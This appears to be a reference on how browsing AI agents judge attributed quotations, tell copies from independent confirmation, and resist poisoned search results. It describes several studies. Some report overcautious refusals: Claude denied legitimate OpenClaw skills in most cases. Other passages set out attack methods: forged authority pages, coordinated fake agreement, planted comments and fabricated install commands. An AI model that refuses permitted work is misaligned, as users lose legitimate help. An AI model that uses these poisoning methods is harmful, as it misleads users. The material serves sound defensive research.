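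Comparing the language helped OpenAI identify the likely origin of a different kind of article on the site. One on Germany refers to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to come up with the phrase, so the article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

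Copied articles that name the right author are harder to deal with. OpenAI found false names on only some of the copies, so others presumably carried the correct ones. A page with the correct name falsely implies that the scholar chose to publish with the institute and so vouches for it. The page still seems accurate when an agent traces the article, because the words are real, the named scholar wrote them, and the origin may be a respected journal.

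The institute's list included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None had heard of the institute, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. UNICEF, which the site names as a partner, denied any partnership.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute strongly rejects the allegations, but Brandt notes that its statement has no person's name on it and does not address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI could not determine how the institute is connected to the operators in Russia, or to a few people in Israel who may have represented it. The evidence of copying doesn't depend on those connections, since anyone can compare the two versions.

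An agent that wants to use one of these articles should therefore cite the original publication and leave the institute out. The article isn't evidence of whether a scholar supports the institute, so an agent that needs to know should look for the affiliation on a page that the scholar controls. An agent should also keep checking after it finds a paper on a well-known research platform. Brandt reports that, according to Meta, the operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

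### How accurately AI systems cite their sources

The Tow Center's test is one of the few that measured tracing directly. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes how researchers gave each tool an excerpt from a news article and asked for the headline, original publisher, date and URL. They ran 1,600 queries, using only excerpts whose original appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. More than 60% of the answers were incorrect, Fortune (2025) reported. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content* describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT rarely indicated that it couldn't find a source and usually gave a false one instead. These tools are long out of date, and a current agent that can run its own phrase searches should do much better.

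Newer studies mostly work in the other direction, letting a model answer a question and then checking the pages it cites. A citation can fail because the page is a poor source or because it doesn't support the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pages that AI models cite support the models' claims. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, fetched each cited page, and had a language model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The 11 commercial models cited relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of their claims. A link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

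More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts from too many pages. The scoring method may also contribute, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a long report with few citations could score badly even if its facts are right. Either way, an agent that traces a quotation through many pages would benefit from recording the address and exact wording of each passage it finds as it goes.

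*Verified Misguidance* put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models and evaluated 761,495 citations. In 27.1% of them, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. In 30.6%, the page did not support the claim, and most of those claims did not appear on the page at all. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but cited pages that did not support the claim 42.3% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. The researchers extracted the cited sentences differently for different companies' models, which may account for part of that gap.

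The suitability score also has a limitation for tracing quotations because it depends on the type of page. A programmer's own blog counts as unsuitable for a question about code, but it is the original source, and the best one available, for what that programmer thinks.

The third study, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), looked at assistants used for fact-checking. The researchers put 100 claims from misinformation-prone topics to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, phrasing each claim both as a fact-checker would and as someone who already believed it would. They judged source quality using published ratings of news outlets and other websites. They then split the answers into single statements and had a model check each one against the cited pages.

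| Study | Failures of source quality | Failures of support |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Not measured | 23% to 61% of claims, commercial models |
| *Verified Misguidance* | 27.1% of citations | 30.6% of citations |
| Vykopal and colleagues | 0.7% to 2.3% of rated sources | 14% to 26% of statements |

The two quality figures differ widely because they measure different things. Vykopal and colleagues counted only sources rated low in credibility, treated social media as mixed, and left out unrated sites. *Verified Misguidance* counts even a respectable blog as a failure if it covers the wrong subject. Human authors also make support errors. A 2015 review cited in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) put the rate of quotation errors in medical papers at 25.4%, and the rate of major errors at 11.9%.

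None of the three studies measured whether a model had found the origin of a quotation. Vykopal and colleagues excluded statements that attribute information to someone else, because their method tended to misjudge such statements. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks mainly test whether a source supports the answer, though *LaunderBench* (2026) has since begun to test whether models notice that several pages share one source. An agent that cited ThePrint for the Bezos quotation on 19 June would have passed a test of whether the source supports the answer, because the quotation was on the page.

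## Telling independent confirmation from repeated copies

Within three days, the invented Bezos quotation was on Instagram, in ThePrint and on a news-summary service. An agent that counted pages would have trusted it more on 20 June than on 18 June, although nobody had found new evidence for it. The agent would have needed independent confirmation, meaning support from a source that did not get the statement from the same origin.

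Copies of a page add little evidence that a quote is real. Suppose a page that quotes an expert is three times as likely to appear if the expert said the words as if not, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, one such page brings the odds to 3 to 1. Ten pages by writers who each heard the expert separately would bring them to 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if nine of the writers copied the first page without checking it, they would have copied a fake just as readily, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

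A copy adds evidence if the person who made it first checked that the quotation was genuine. If a newspaper's editors print 60% of the genuine quotations they come across but only 30% of the fake ones, finding a quotation in that newspaper doubles the odds that it is genuine.

Sources can also be partly dependent, like ten economists who forecast unemployment from the same government data. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed, equally large errors: *k* estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the ten forecasts are worth about 1.8 independent forecasts, and a thousand would be worth slightly less than two.

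People also mistake repeated copies for independent confirmation. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), a study of Twitter discussions about COVID-19, describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people tend to give a claim the same weight whether its many reports come from one primary source or several.

### Five pages, two origins

To avoid mistaking copies for independent confirmation, an agent can group pages by origin before it weighs them. In this invented example, a hydrologist named Ines Lindqvist gives a talk in Oslo on a Monday about a shrinking reservoir. An agent later finds five pages about the talk.

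| Page | Published | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Post by an unverified account | Monday, 18:10 | "Lindquist in Bergen today: reservoir down to 14% by August" |
| 2. News aggregator | Monday, 19:00 | The same sentence, with a link to page 1 |
| 3. Blog | Tuesday, 08:30 | Ines Lindquist told a Bergen audience that only 14% of the water would be left by late summer. No link |
| 4. University transcript of the recording | Tuesday, 10:00 | "We could be down to 40 percent by August if the spring stays dry" |
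| 5. Local newspaper | Tuesday, 15:00 | The sentence from page 4, after an introduction that matches the university's word for word. No link |

The link groups page 2 with page 1. Page 3 has no link and its wording is different, but like page 1 it misspells Lindqvist's name as "Lindquist" and puts the talk in Bergen instead of Oslo. Shared errors like these are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two people who attended the talk would both write "Oslo" because the talk was there, but they would be very unlikely to make the same two mistakes independently.

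Timing helps show who copied whom. The blog appeared 14 hours after the post, so the post's author can't have copied the sentence from the blog, but both could have used an earlier page that the agent hasn't found.

Page 5 belongs with page 4 because they share wording. The matching quotation is weak evidence of copying, since two careful reporters would write down the same words. The matching introduction is much stronger evidence, since the newspaper's reporter is very unlikely to have written the university's sentences by chance.

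The 14% figure appears on three pages and 40% on two, but each traces back to a single source, a post for 14% and a transcript for 40%. The transcript is more reliable because it comes from a recording, while the post has two known errors and its writer could easily have misheard "forty" as "fourteen". The agent should report 40%, along with the condition about a dry spring that the post left out.

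The number of origins also depends on the question. The agent has two origins for what Lindqvist said, but only one for how far the reservoir will fall, because both rest on her forecast. Even five reporters taking accurate notes in the room would have confirmed only what she said. To confirm the forecast, the agent would need something like another hydrologist's separate estimate.

### Copies in the news

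Copying is common even among professional news outlets. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, meaning an article that shared most of the same overlapping five-word sequences. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and was missing the matches for many copied articles.

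They then labeled 150 of the linked pairs by hand, with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 one had licensed material from the other or both had licensed it from a third party. Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices. An agent should therefore check for agency credits and common ownership before counting two newspapers as two sources.

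Matching text works well for reprints but fails when the article has been reworded. It caught 92% of reprints that researchers had edited the way a newspaper might, but none of the 600 rewrites they made with three AI models. It would also miss the blog in the Lindqvist example. A second method checks for names of people, places and organizations that aren't in the earlier article, since a rewrite seldom adds any. This distinguished AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it identified only 17% of real articles that shared a source with another article.

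Metales and colleagues also tested whether copies sway language models. They made up claims about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports they were shown. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. When all three came from one outlet, it accepted none. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three identical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After three reports in different words, it accepted every claim. A note that the reports were all one wire story cut its acceptance rate to zero for the identical reports and to 36% for the reworded ones.

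One remedy is to show the model only one report from each group. Researchers tested this with real articles into which they had inserted claims. A model called phi4 went from accepting roughly 60% of copied lies to accepting 9%, but it also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount on lies but accepted 10 points fewer true claims. An agent can get this benefit while keeping the copies if it lists them under their origin. This is safer than deleting them because one copy may contain a date or link that the others lack.

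These models are old, but Shao and colleagues tested current ones on a more abstract version of the problem. Each model read six reports, three from each of two sources, and estimated the probability that a statement was true. The researchers told the models how reliable a single report was and how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. In some trials they also told them to count each source once.

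That rule is exactly right for copies, but it discards evidence when reports from one source can contain separate errors, as when several reporters each take notes at the same talk. In 744 cases of this second kind, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule every time, and their average squared error rose by as much as if they had been about 21 percentage points off in every case. Without the instruction, both had been almost exactly right. The best current models can evidently combine dependent reports when they know how the reports depend on each other, but on the web they first have to find that out.

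### SearchGEO: when someone fakes the agreement

The copies described so far were mostly made by habit or accident, but people also fake agreement on purpose. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread made-up expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker.

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of manipulation in a test called SearchGEO, published in June 2026. They gave 13 models 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models searched real Google results in which the researchers had replaced one or three of the ten entries with material promoting a made-up product or service. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended that product or service, even with a caveat such as advice to see a professional.

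Hidden commands and misleading search snippets almost never worked. Three other kinds of manipulation did much better:

- forged authority, a single page that seems to come from an institution or a qualified expert
- apparent agreement, three pages of different types, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, that recommend the same thing without mentioning each other
- agreement with citations, an authoritative-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum thread that cites both

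| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Agreement with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
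| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

On average, citations between the pages made the manipulation work better, even though they openly showed that the three pages depended on one. An agent that followed the links and grouped the pages would have been left with one unsupported page.

The researchers also varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two pages of different types, and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page or changing the pages' position in the results made almost no difference. Llama 3.2 was likewise not swayed by repeats from one outlet, but it was by repeats from three. Both models seem to discount an obvious repeat but count each new outlet as independent confirmation, so anyone who can publish under several names can mislead them.

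When attacks with citations failed, 15% of the answers were still noticeably closer to the false claim than the same model's answers to the same questions without planted pages.

The two models that best resisted the planted results seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged those results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on its training. Training would help much less with a statement an expert posted yesterday. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question, far more than either, and did worse than both.

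A warning in the model's instructions helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues adapted guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, to instruct models to examine sources, treat web content as possibly hostile and require two or three independent sources for a claim. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, the warning didn't help against agreement with citations, where the rate went from 65.9% to 68.2%. Three planted pages look like the two or three independent sources required, so a model that can't recognize their common origin may treat the requirement as met.

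SearchGEO used GPT-5.4-mini to write the planted pages and judge the answers, even though it was also one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of its verdicts in a sample. The questions were about products and services, not quotations. Agents that know how to trace a quotation might do better with attributions than these rates suggest, because a real statement by an expert often has a genuine origin to find, while an invented product has none.

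### Installing add-on skills

The same researchers ran a smaller test in which a mistake would have more direct consequences. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, can install "skills" that add abilities such as booking flights or running payroll. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for ten such high-stakes tasks.

With no planted pages in the search results, Claude denied that OpenClaw or its skills were a legitimate option in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. When the researchers planted three pages that agreed on a fabricated skill, Claude rejected it in all 10 cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all 10 and supplied the command to install it. In a wider test across OpenClaw and two other skill systems, Claude accepted none of 18 fabricated skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted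 17 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

Claude's perfect score in the main test therefore doesn't show that it can tell real things from invented ones. Its refusals were fairly specific, though, as it made no such false rejections in a few clean tests with a rival assistant and other developer tools, or when the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill could only read information. It seems to have been reacting to the combination of an unfamiliar system and a risky action. An agent that treated experts the same way might dismiss a genuine researcher because it had never heard of the platform where the researcher posts.

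### Newer models

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, ran a similar test in September with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi-K3. They mixed pages about nonexistent brands into a collection of 72,039 real web pages and asked the models for shopping advice. The same false claim appeared as a bare assertion, within a natural-looking guide or review, and on a page with ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that seemed to support it.

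When Claude Opus 4.8 came across a fake brand, it recommended it 29.7% of the time with the bare assertion and 51.6% with the apparent support. GPT-5.6-sol's rate rose from 33.3% to 46.8%, while Kimi-K3's hardly changed. These rates aren't comparable with SearchGEO's, because Bi and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had seen the fake brand, and they treated even "worth considering" as a recommendation. But the results show that newer models still had the problem. Neither test includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

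The models searched specifically for evidence about the fake brand and opened a new page from outside the planted set in only about 2% of cases. A prompt urging caution raised this to 17% and reduced recommendations of the brand for most models, though it made the answers of all ten slightly less useful. With that prompt, the models made these checks equally often whatever form the claim took, but they recommended the brand in 28.6% of cases with the bare assertion and 38.6% with the apparent support. The apparent support made the checks less effective, so an agent also has to know what to look for, such as whether the ratings and reports have a source outside the brand's own page.

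### One comment in many reports

An agent can also be misled by a single page if that page turns up in many searches. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied agents that run many searches and write a report (*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, 2026). They asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, restaurants and investments. Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept coming up, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products.

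The researchers then simulated an attack by adding a sentence of about 13 words to the search summary of one such page before the agent received it, leaving the real web unchanged. When a search returned the altered page, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented product or service in the sentence. Across all runs, including those in which the page never came up, the share was 22% to 37%. When the agents instead received whole Reddit threads with a longer comment added at the end, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the invention, though the comment made up less than 4% of the text they retrieved.

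All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so current agents may well resist better. An earlier paper, *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also found that one unreliable page could mislead many models of that generation, with a success rate of up to 90.5%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't try the attack on commercial products without putting false material on the live web, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports were to user-written pages, against 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent.

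The simplest defense is to block such sites. This lowered one agent's automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that the score is not very sensitive to which sources a report uses. The loss could be much greater for questions about experts, because the blocked sites included YouTube and Medium, where a specialist's own lecture or essay may be the original source. Filtering out odd-sounding text would make things worse, since the planted sentences read more smoothly than real users' comments.

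Recurring pages also undermine the common practice of checking an answer with a second AI system. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest. If two agents found the same Reddit thread, their agreement adds almost no evidence. To detect this, the user has to compare the sources the agents cite.

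### When agents copy each other

AI agents can also create new copies. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a small simulated web where agents could exchange messages, search and publish articles. Some agents were told to promote a false claim. Whenever one of the others accepted the claim, it published a supporting article that the rest could find as evidence. In the worst case, 96% of the agents not told to promote the claim accepted it. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Corrections worked better than general warnings, but none of the measures removed the false belief completely.

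*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether having more publishers makes a difference. In this November experiment, a model read three reports that all rested on one unsupported claim. It wrongly marked the claim as verified in 78.3% of 60 cases when several publishers had issued the reports, and in 75.0% when a single publisher had issued all three, a difference that could easily be chance. The model was also right in all 60 cases where a true claim had proper support, so it could recognize good evidence but accepted bad evidence too readily.

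This result seems to conflict with SearchGEO, where more sources meant more success, but it doesn't show that models are immune to apparent agreement. Boots kept the number of reports at three throughout and always showed the model where they came from. In half of the tasks, the model failed every time even with one publisher, so adding publishers couldn't raise the failure rate.

A second part of the study looked at corrections. Twelve agents worked together as researchers, verifiers, publishers and coordinators after false material had reached one of them. Boots then sent all of them a correction. The agents repaired 16 of 63 faulty reports when the correction named only the original source, and 36 when it also named the reports that depended on that source. The longer correction may have helped for other reasons, such as giving the agents more relevant text. All of these results come from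 one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two made-up briefing tasks with a single chance to reconsider, so larger models could behave quite differently.

A browsing agent that has grouped its pages by origin already has the kind of list that helped in this experiment. If it learned that ThePrint had withdrawn the Bezos quotation, it could find its other notes from that origin and remove the news summary's version too.

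## How much an expert's name should count, and how much it sways models

After an agent has traced its pages and grouped the copies, it may be left with a single post in an expert's name, from an account it couldn't confirm. The expert's knowledge makes the post good evidence if it is genuine, but a fake post is worth nothing as evidence. The agent can allow for both possibilities, so it can use the post without first settling whether it is genuine.

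### Weighing a post that may be fake

Suppose that people living below a dam suspect it of leaking, and that an agent has read enough to put the chance at 20%. It then finds a post claiming a leak on an account in the name of Ines Lindqvist, the invented hydrologist from the Oslo talk. How far the post should raise the 20% depends on three probabilities:

- *g*₁ is the probability that Lindqvist would post this if the dam were leaking. It might be only 10%, because she may not know about the leak or may tell the authorities instead.
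- *g*₀ is the probability that she would post it if the dam were sound. Experts make mistakes, so this might be 1%.
- *f* is the probability that somebody would fake such a post in her name. For an account the agent can't confirm, it might be 5%, whether or not the dam is leaking.

If the dam is leaking, the agent will find such a post with a probability of about *g*₁ + *f*, since either Lindqvist or an impostor could have written it. If the dam is sound, the probability is about *g*₀ + *f*. (Both sums ignore the small chance that she and an impostor both post.) The likelihood ratio is therefore

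(*g*₁ + *f*) / (*g*₀ + *f*)

which here is 0.15 / 0.06, or 2.5. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.625 to 1, or 38%.

Now suppose the agent finds that Lindqvist's university page links to the account. A faker would have to hijack the account, so *f* might drop to 0.05%, which would raise the ratio to about 9.6.

| What the agent knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a leak |
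|---|---|---|
| Before the post | | 20% |
| Post on an unconfirmed account | 2.5 | 38% |
| Post on a confirmed account | 9.6 | about 70% |
| The post is a proven fake | 1 | 20% |
| Three copies of the unconfirmed post, wrongly counted as independent | 15.6 | 80% |

As the last row shows, an agent that miscounted copies would end up more confident than one that had confirmed the account.

If the post is proven fake, the agent's estimate of the chance of a leak returns to 20%, because an impostor was equally likely to post it whether or not there was a leak. The estimate should fall below 20% only if impostors are more likely to post the claim when it is false. If they would post about a leak with a probability of 6% when there is none and 3% when there is one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the chance of a leak falls to 11%. That could happen if people with real evidence of a leak had no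 need to impersonate an expert.

The same numbers imply a 36% chance that Lindqvist wrote the unconfirmed post. The agent's 38% is a weighted average of what it should believe if she did (71%) and if she didn't (20%).

### The limit that fakes set

The chance of a fake limits how much any name can count. Even if Lindqvist never made mistakes, so that *g*₀ was zero, the ratio would be only 3 with *f* at 5%, and the chance of a leak would be 43%. If her account were confirmed, that chance would be 98%. Learning how good an expert is should therefore change little about how much an agent trusts an unconfirmed post. An agent that runs ten searches on Lindqvist's prizes and publications would do better to use one of them to look for a link to her account.

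Nobody has published reliable values for *f*, which must vary enormously between people and subjects, but a rough comparison is often enough. If *f* is far below *g*₀, confirming the account changes little. For example, hardly anyone has a reason to fake a mathematician's correction of a typo, so an agent can take one more or less at face value. If *f* is far above *g*₁, as it may well be when a famous investor seems to recommend a new cryptocurrency, the post is nearly worthless until the agent confirms the account.

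### Goldman's and Walton's questions

Confirming an account lowers only *f*. How much the expert's statement should then count depends on the gap between *g*₁ and *g*₀, and philosophers have studied how an outsider can judge that gap.

Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* is about a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree, appraisals such as degrees and professional standing, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thought the track record might be the best of these. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

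An expert's interests can make *g*₁ and *g*₀ nearly equal. If a dam operator's chief engineer would announce that the dam is sound whether or not it is, the ratio is close to 1, even when the engineer is highly qualified and the account is certainly genuine. Goldman also pointed out that followers add nothing to a guru's opinion if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. The same is true of copied pages.

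Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, proposed six critical questions for any appeal to expert opinion. In simplified form they are:

1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Is the person an expert in the relevant field?
3. What did the person say that implies the claim?
4. Is the person trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence is the statement based on?

Bezos's public forecast of a labor shortage easily passes the third question but does badly on the second, and also on the fourth because of his AI venture.

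An agent reading an unverified post has to start with the third question. In his fuller version, Walton asks whether someone has quoted the expert, whether they name the source and whether anyone can verify it. The other five questions, like all of Goldman's evidence, are mostly about the expert, so they don't help until the agent has some reason to think the expert said what the post attributes to them.

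### Trust by default

Philosophers also disagree about whether a hearer needs any such evidence before believing what someone says. In the 18th century, David Hume argued that people trust reports because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to believe others, and that children couldn't learn without this. In 1993, Tyler Burge defended a modern version of default trust, in which a person may accept an intelligible statement presented as true unless there is a stronger reason not to. Elizabeth Fricker objected in 1994 that default trust excuses gullibility, and that a hearer must always watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or incompetent.

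A browsing agent has to trust some pages by default, because it could never finish a check if it had to verify every page before believing it. Every check in this reference ends at a page the agent accepts without further checking, such as a university's staff directory.

But accepting an attribution means trusting the writer of the page to report the expert accurately and trusting the expert to be right. Reid's argument is about people who speak for themselves, and it is less convincing for a stranger who speaks in somebody else's name. Fricker's kind of watchfulness is also much easier for an agent than for a person in conversation, since the agent can often look for the original in a few seconds. Default trust seems reasonable for the many attributions that nobody would gain from faking, and much less so for the rest.

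### When the name hardly matters, and when it is the whole point

Sometimes the agent can check the claim directly. If a post in Terence Tao's name contains a proof that a computer can verify step by step, the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether Tao wrote it. His name might still help the agent decide whether the proof is worth checking.

An agent can recompute an average from a published dataset no matter who published it, but it usually can't tell from the data whether somebody made up the numbers. It therefore still has a reason to care who collected them.

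Sometimes the user wants to know whether the expert made the statement. If a user asks whether Lindqvist has warned about the dam, the agent needs to estimate the probability that she wrote the post. Confirming that the account is hers raises that probability from 36% to 98%. It raises the probability that the dam is leaking only from 38% to about 70%, because she could be wrong.

Some statements become true when the right person makes them. When a chief executive announces that she is resigning, there may be no separate fact to look up. The hijacker's post about bitcoin funds moved the market because investors thought it came from the SEC, the only body that could approve the funds.

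### Judging whether a model was right to defer

In 2026 several groups measured how strongly words like "professor" or "verified source" sway language models. Most of them ask a model a question, add a sentence in which somebody endorses an answer, usually a wrong one, and count how often the model switches. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that switching to a wrong answer isn't always a failure, because the model has no answer key and good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer. They judge each switch by the evidence available at the time, using Bayes' rule, on which the formula above rests, as the ideal standard.

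Whether a model should defer to an expert depends partly on how sure it was of its own answer. Suppose it gives its answer to a four-option question a probability of 60% and the runner-up 20%. A professor who is right 90% of the time then endorses the runner-up. If the professor's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, the professor is 27 times as likely to endorse the runner-up when it is correct as when the model's answer is correct. The runner-up is now nine times as probable as the model's answer, so the model should switch. If the model had given its own answer 99% and the runner-up 0.3%, it should have kept its answer.

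All this assumes that the professor exists. If there is an even chance that somebody invented the professor and picked an answer at random, the 27 drops to about 4, and the runner-up is only slightly ahead. If the inventor wants to mislead, the endorsement is worth even less. In the experiments, the label is part of the prompt, and the model can't check it.

### From first-year student to physician

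In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether models defer more to higher-ranking endorsers. They gave exam questions in algebra, law and medicine to 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each question appeared once on its own, four times with the correct answer endorsed and four times with a wrong answer endorsed. For medicine, the endorsers were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. Each endorsement said only that this person thought the answer was, for example, B.

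The clearest pattern came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which on its own answered 54.3% of the medical questions in MedQA correctly. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a physician did. The model also became more confident in these wrong answers. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

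Under the formula, a physician's endorsement should count for more than a first-year student's, since the physician presumably makes fewer mistakes. The gain from a correct endorsement and the loss from a wrong one are almost the same size, so the model comes out ahead if slightly more than 48% of the endorsements labeled as a physician's are right. If 90% were right, it would gain about 31 points, assuming that physicians do equally well on the questions that are hard for the model. This deference would be very useful to an agent that gets the label from a hospital's staff system, but it would harm one that reads the label on an anonymous page if most of the supposed physicians were people trying to mislead it.

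Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as other models. The evidence for that is weak, because the researchers took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options instead of having the model write out an answer. The models may therefore have had little chance to reason.

They also found that the expert label and the professional writing style are connected inside the models. They used pairs of correct answers, one in a professional style and one in a student's, to extract a pattern of internal activity associated with sounding like an expert. The answers contained no job titles, but subtracting the pattern still made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement. An impostor can easily fake both the title and the style.

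### The words "verified source"

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared two ways of endorsing the same wrong answer to a trivia question. One was a note that began "According to the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert and said they were pretty sure. The models answered in their own words.

The note made seven of the eight models abandon between 45% and 88% of the answers they had gotten right without it. The user's claim had much less effect on most of them. For five models, the researchers give the increase in wrong answers for both versions:

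| Model | "Verified source" | User who claims expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 points | +20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 points | +15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

Gemini's high accuracy without the note doesn't fully explain its stability. It was right 97% of the time, but Grok was right 91% of the time and still changed most of its correct answers when the note was added. The result for Gemini is somewhat less certain than the others because the researchers' software could interpret only 77% of its replies.

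Whether the other models made a mistake depends on how reliable the word "verified" is. In a company's own system, where only trusted software can attach it, the word may mean that somebody checked, and deferring to it is sensible. On a web page, anyone can type it, and an impostor is at least as likely to do so as a real expert, so it shouldn't lower an agent's estimate of *f*. Gemma-4 nevertheless seems to have responded mainly to this kind of wording. It gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged suggestion, 21% after a firm one, and 66% after even a weak mention of a verified source.

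The effect of an endorsement also depends on where it appears. Kumar and Chopra repeated the test on four open models with the endorsement in a block presented as a retrieved document, which is closer to what a browsing agent sees. Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong answer 41% of the time, compared with 85% for the inserted note, and GPT-OSS-20B did so 70% of the time, compared with 98%. The endorsement misled the models less often when it appeared in a document, but it still misled them often. The test doesn't show what an agent would do with the answer.

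### Experts, tools and users

Shapira and colleagues tested four newer models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. The models answered difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers had the user or a source endorse the wrong answer that another model found most plausible. All four models followed a credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or several experts in agreement, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the one endorsed by the more trustworthy of the two.

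In one version, the prompt stated how often the source had been right before. The models followed it more as this rate went from 20% to 50% to 90%, which is the correct direction. How far they should have moved is harder to determine, because it depends on which mistakes the source tends to make. On a question with ten options, the likelihood ratio of the endorsed answer against the model's own would be:

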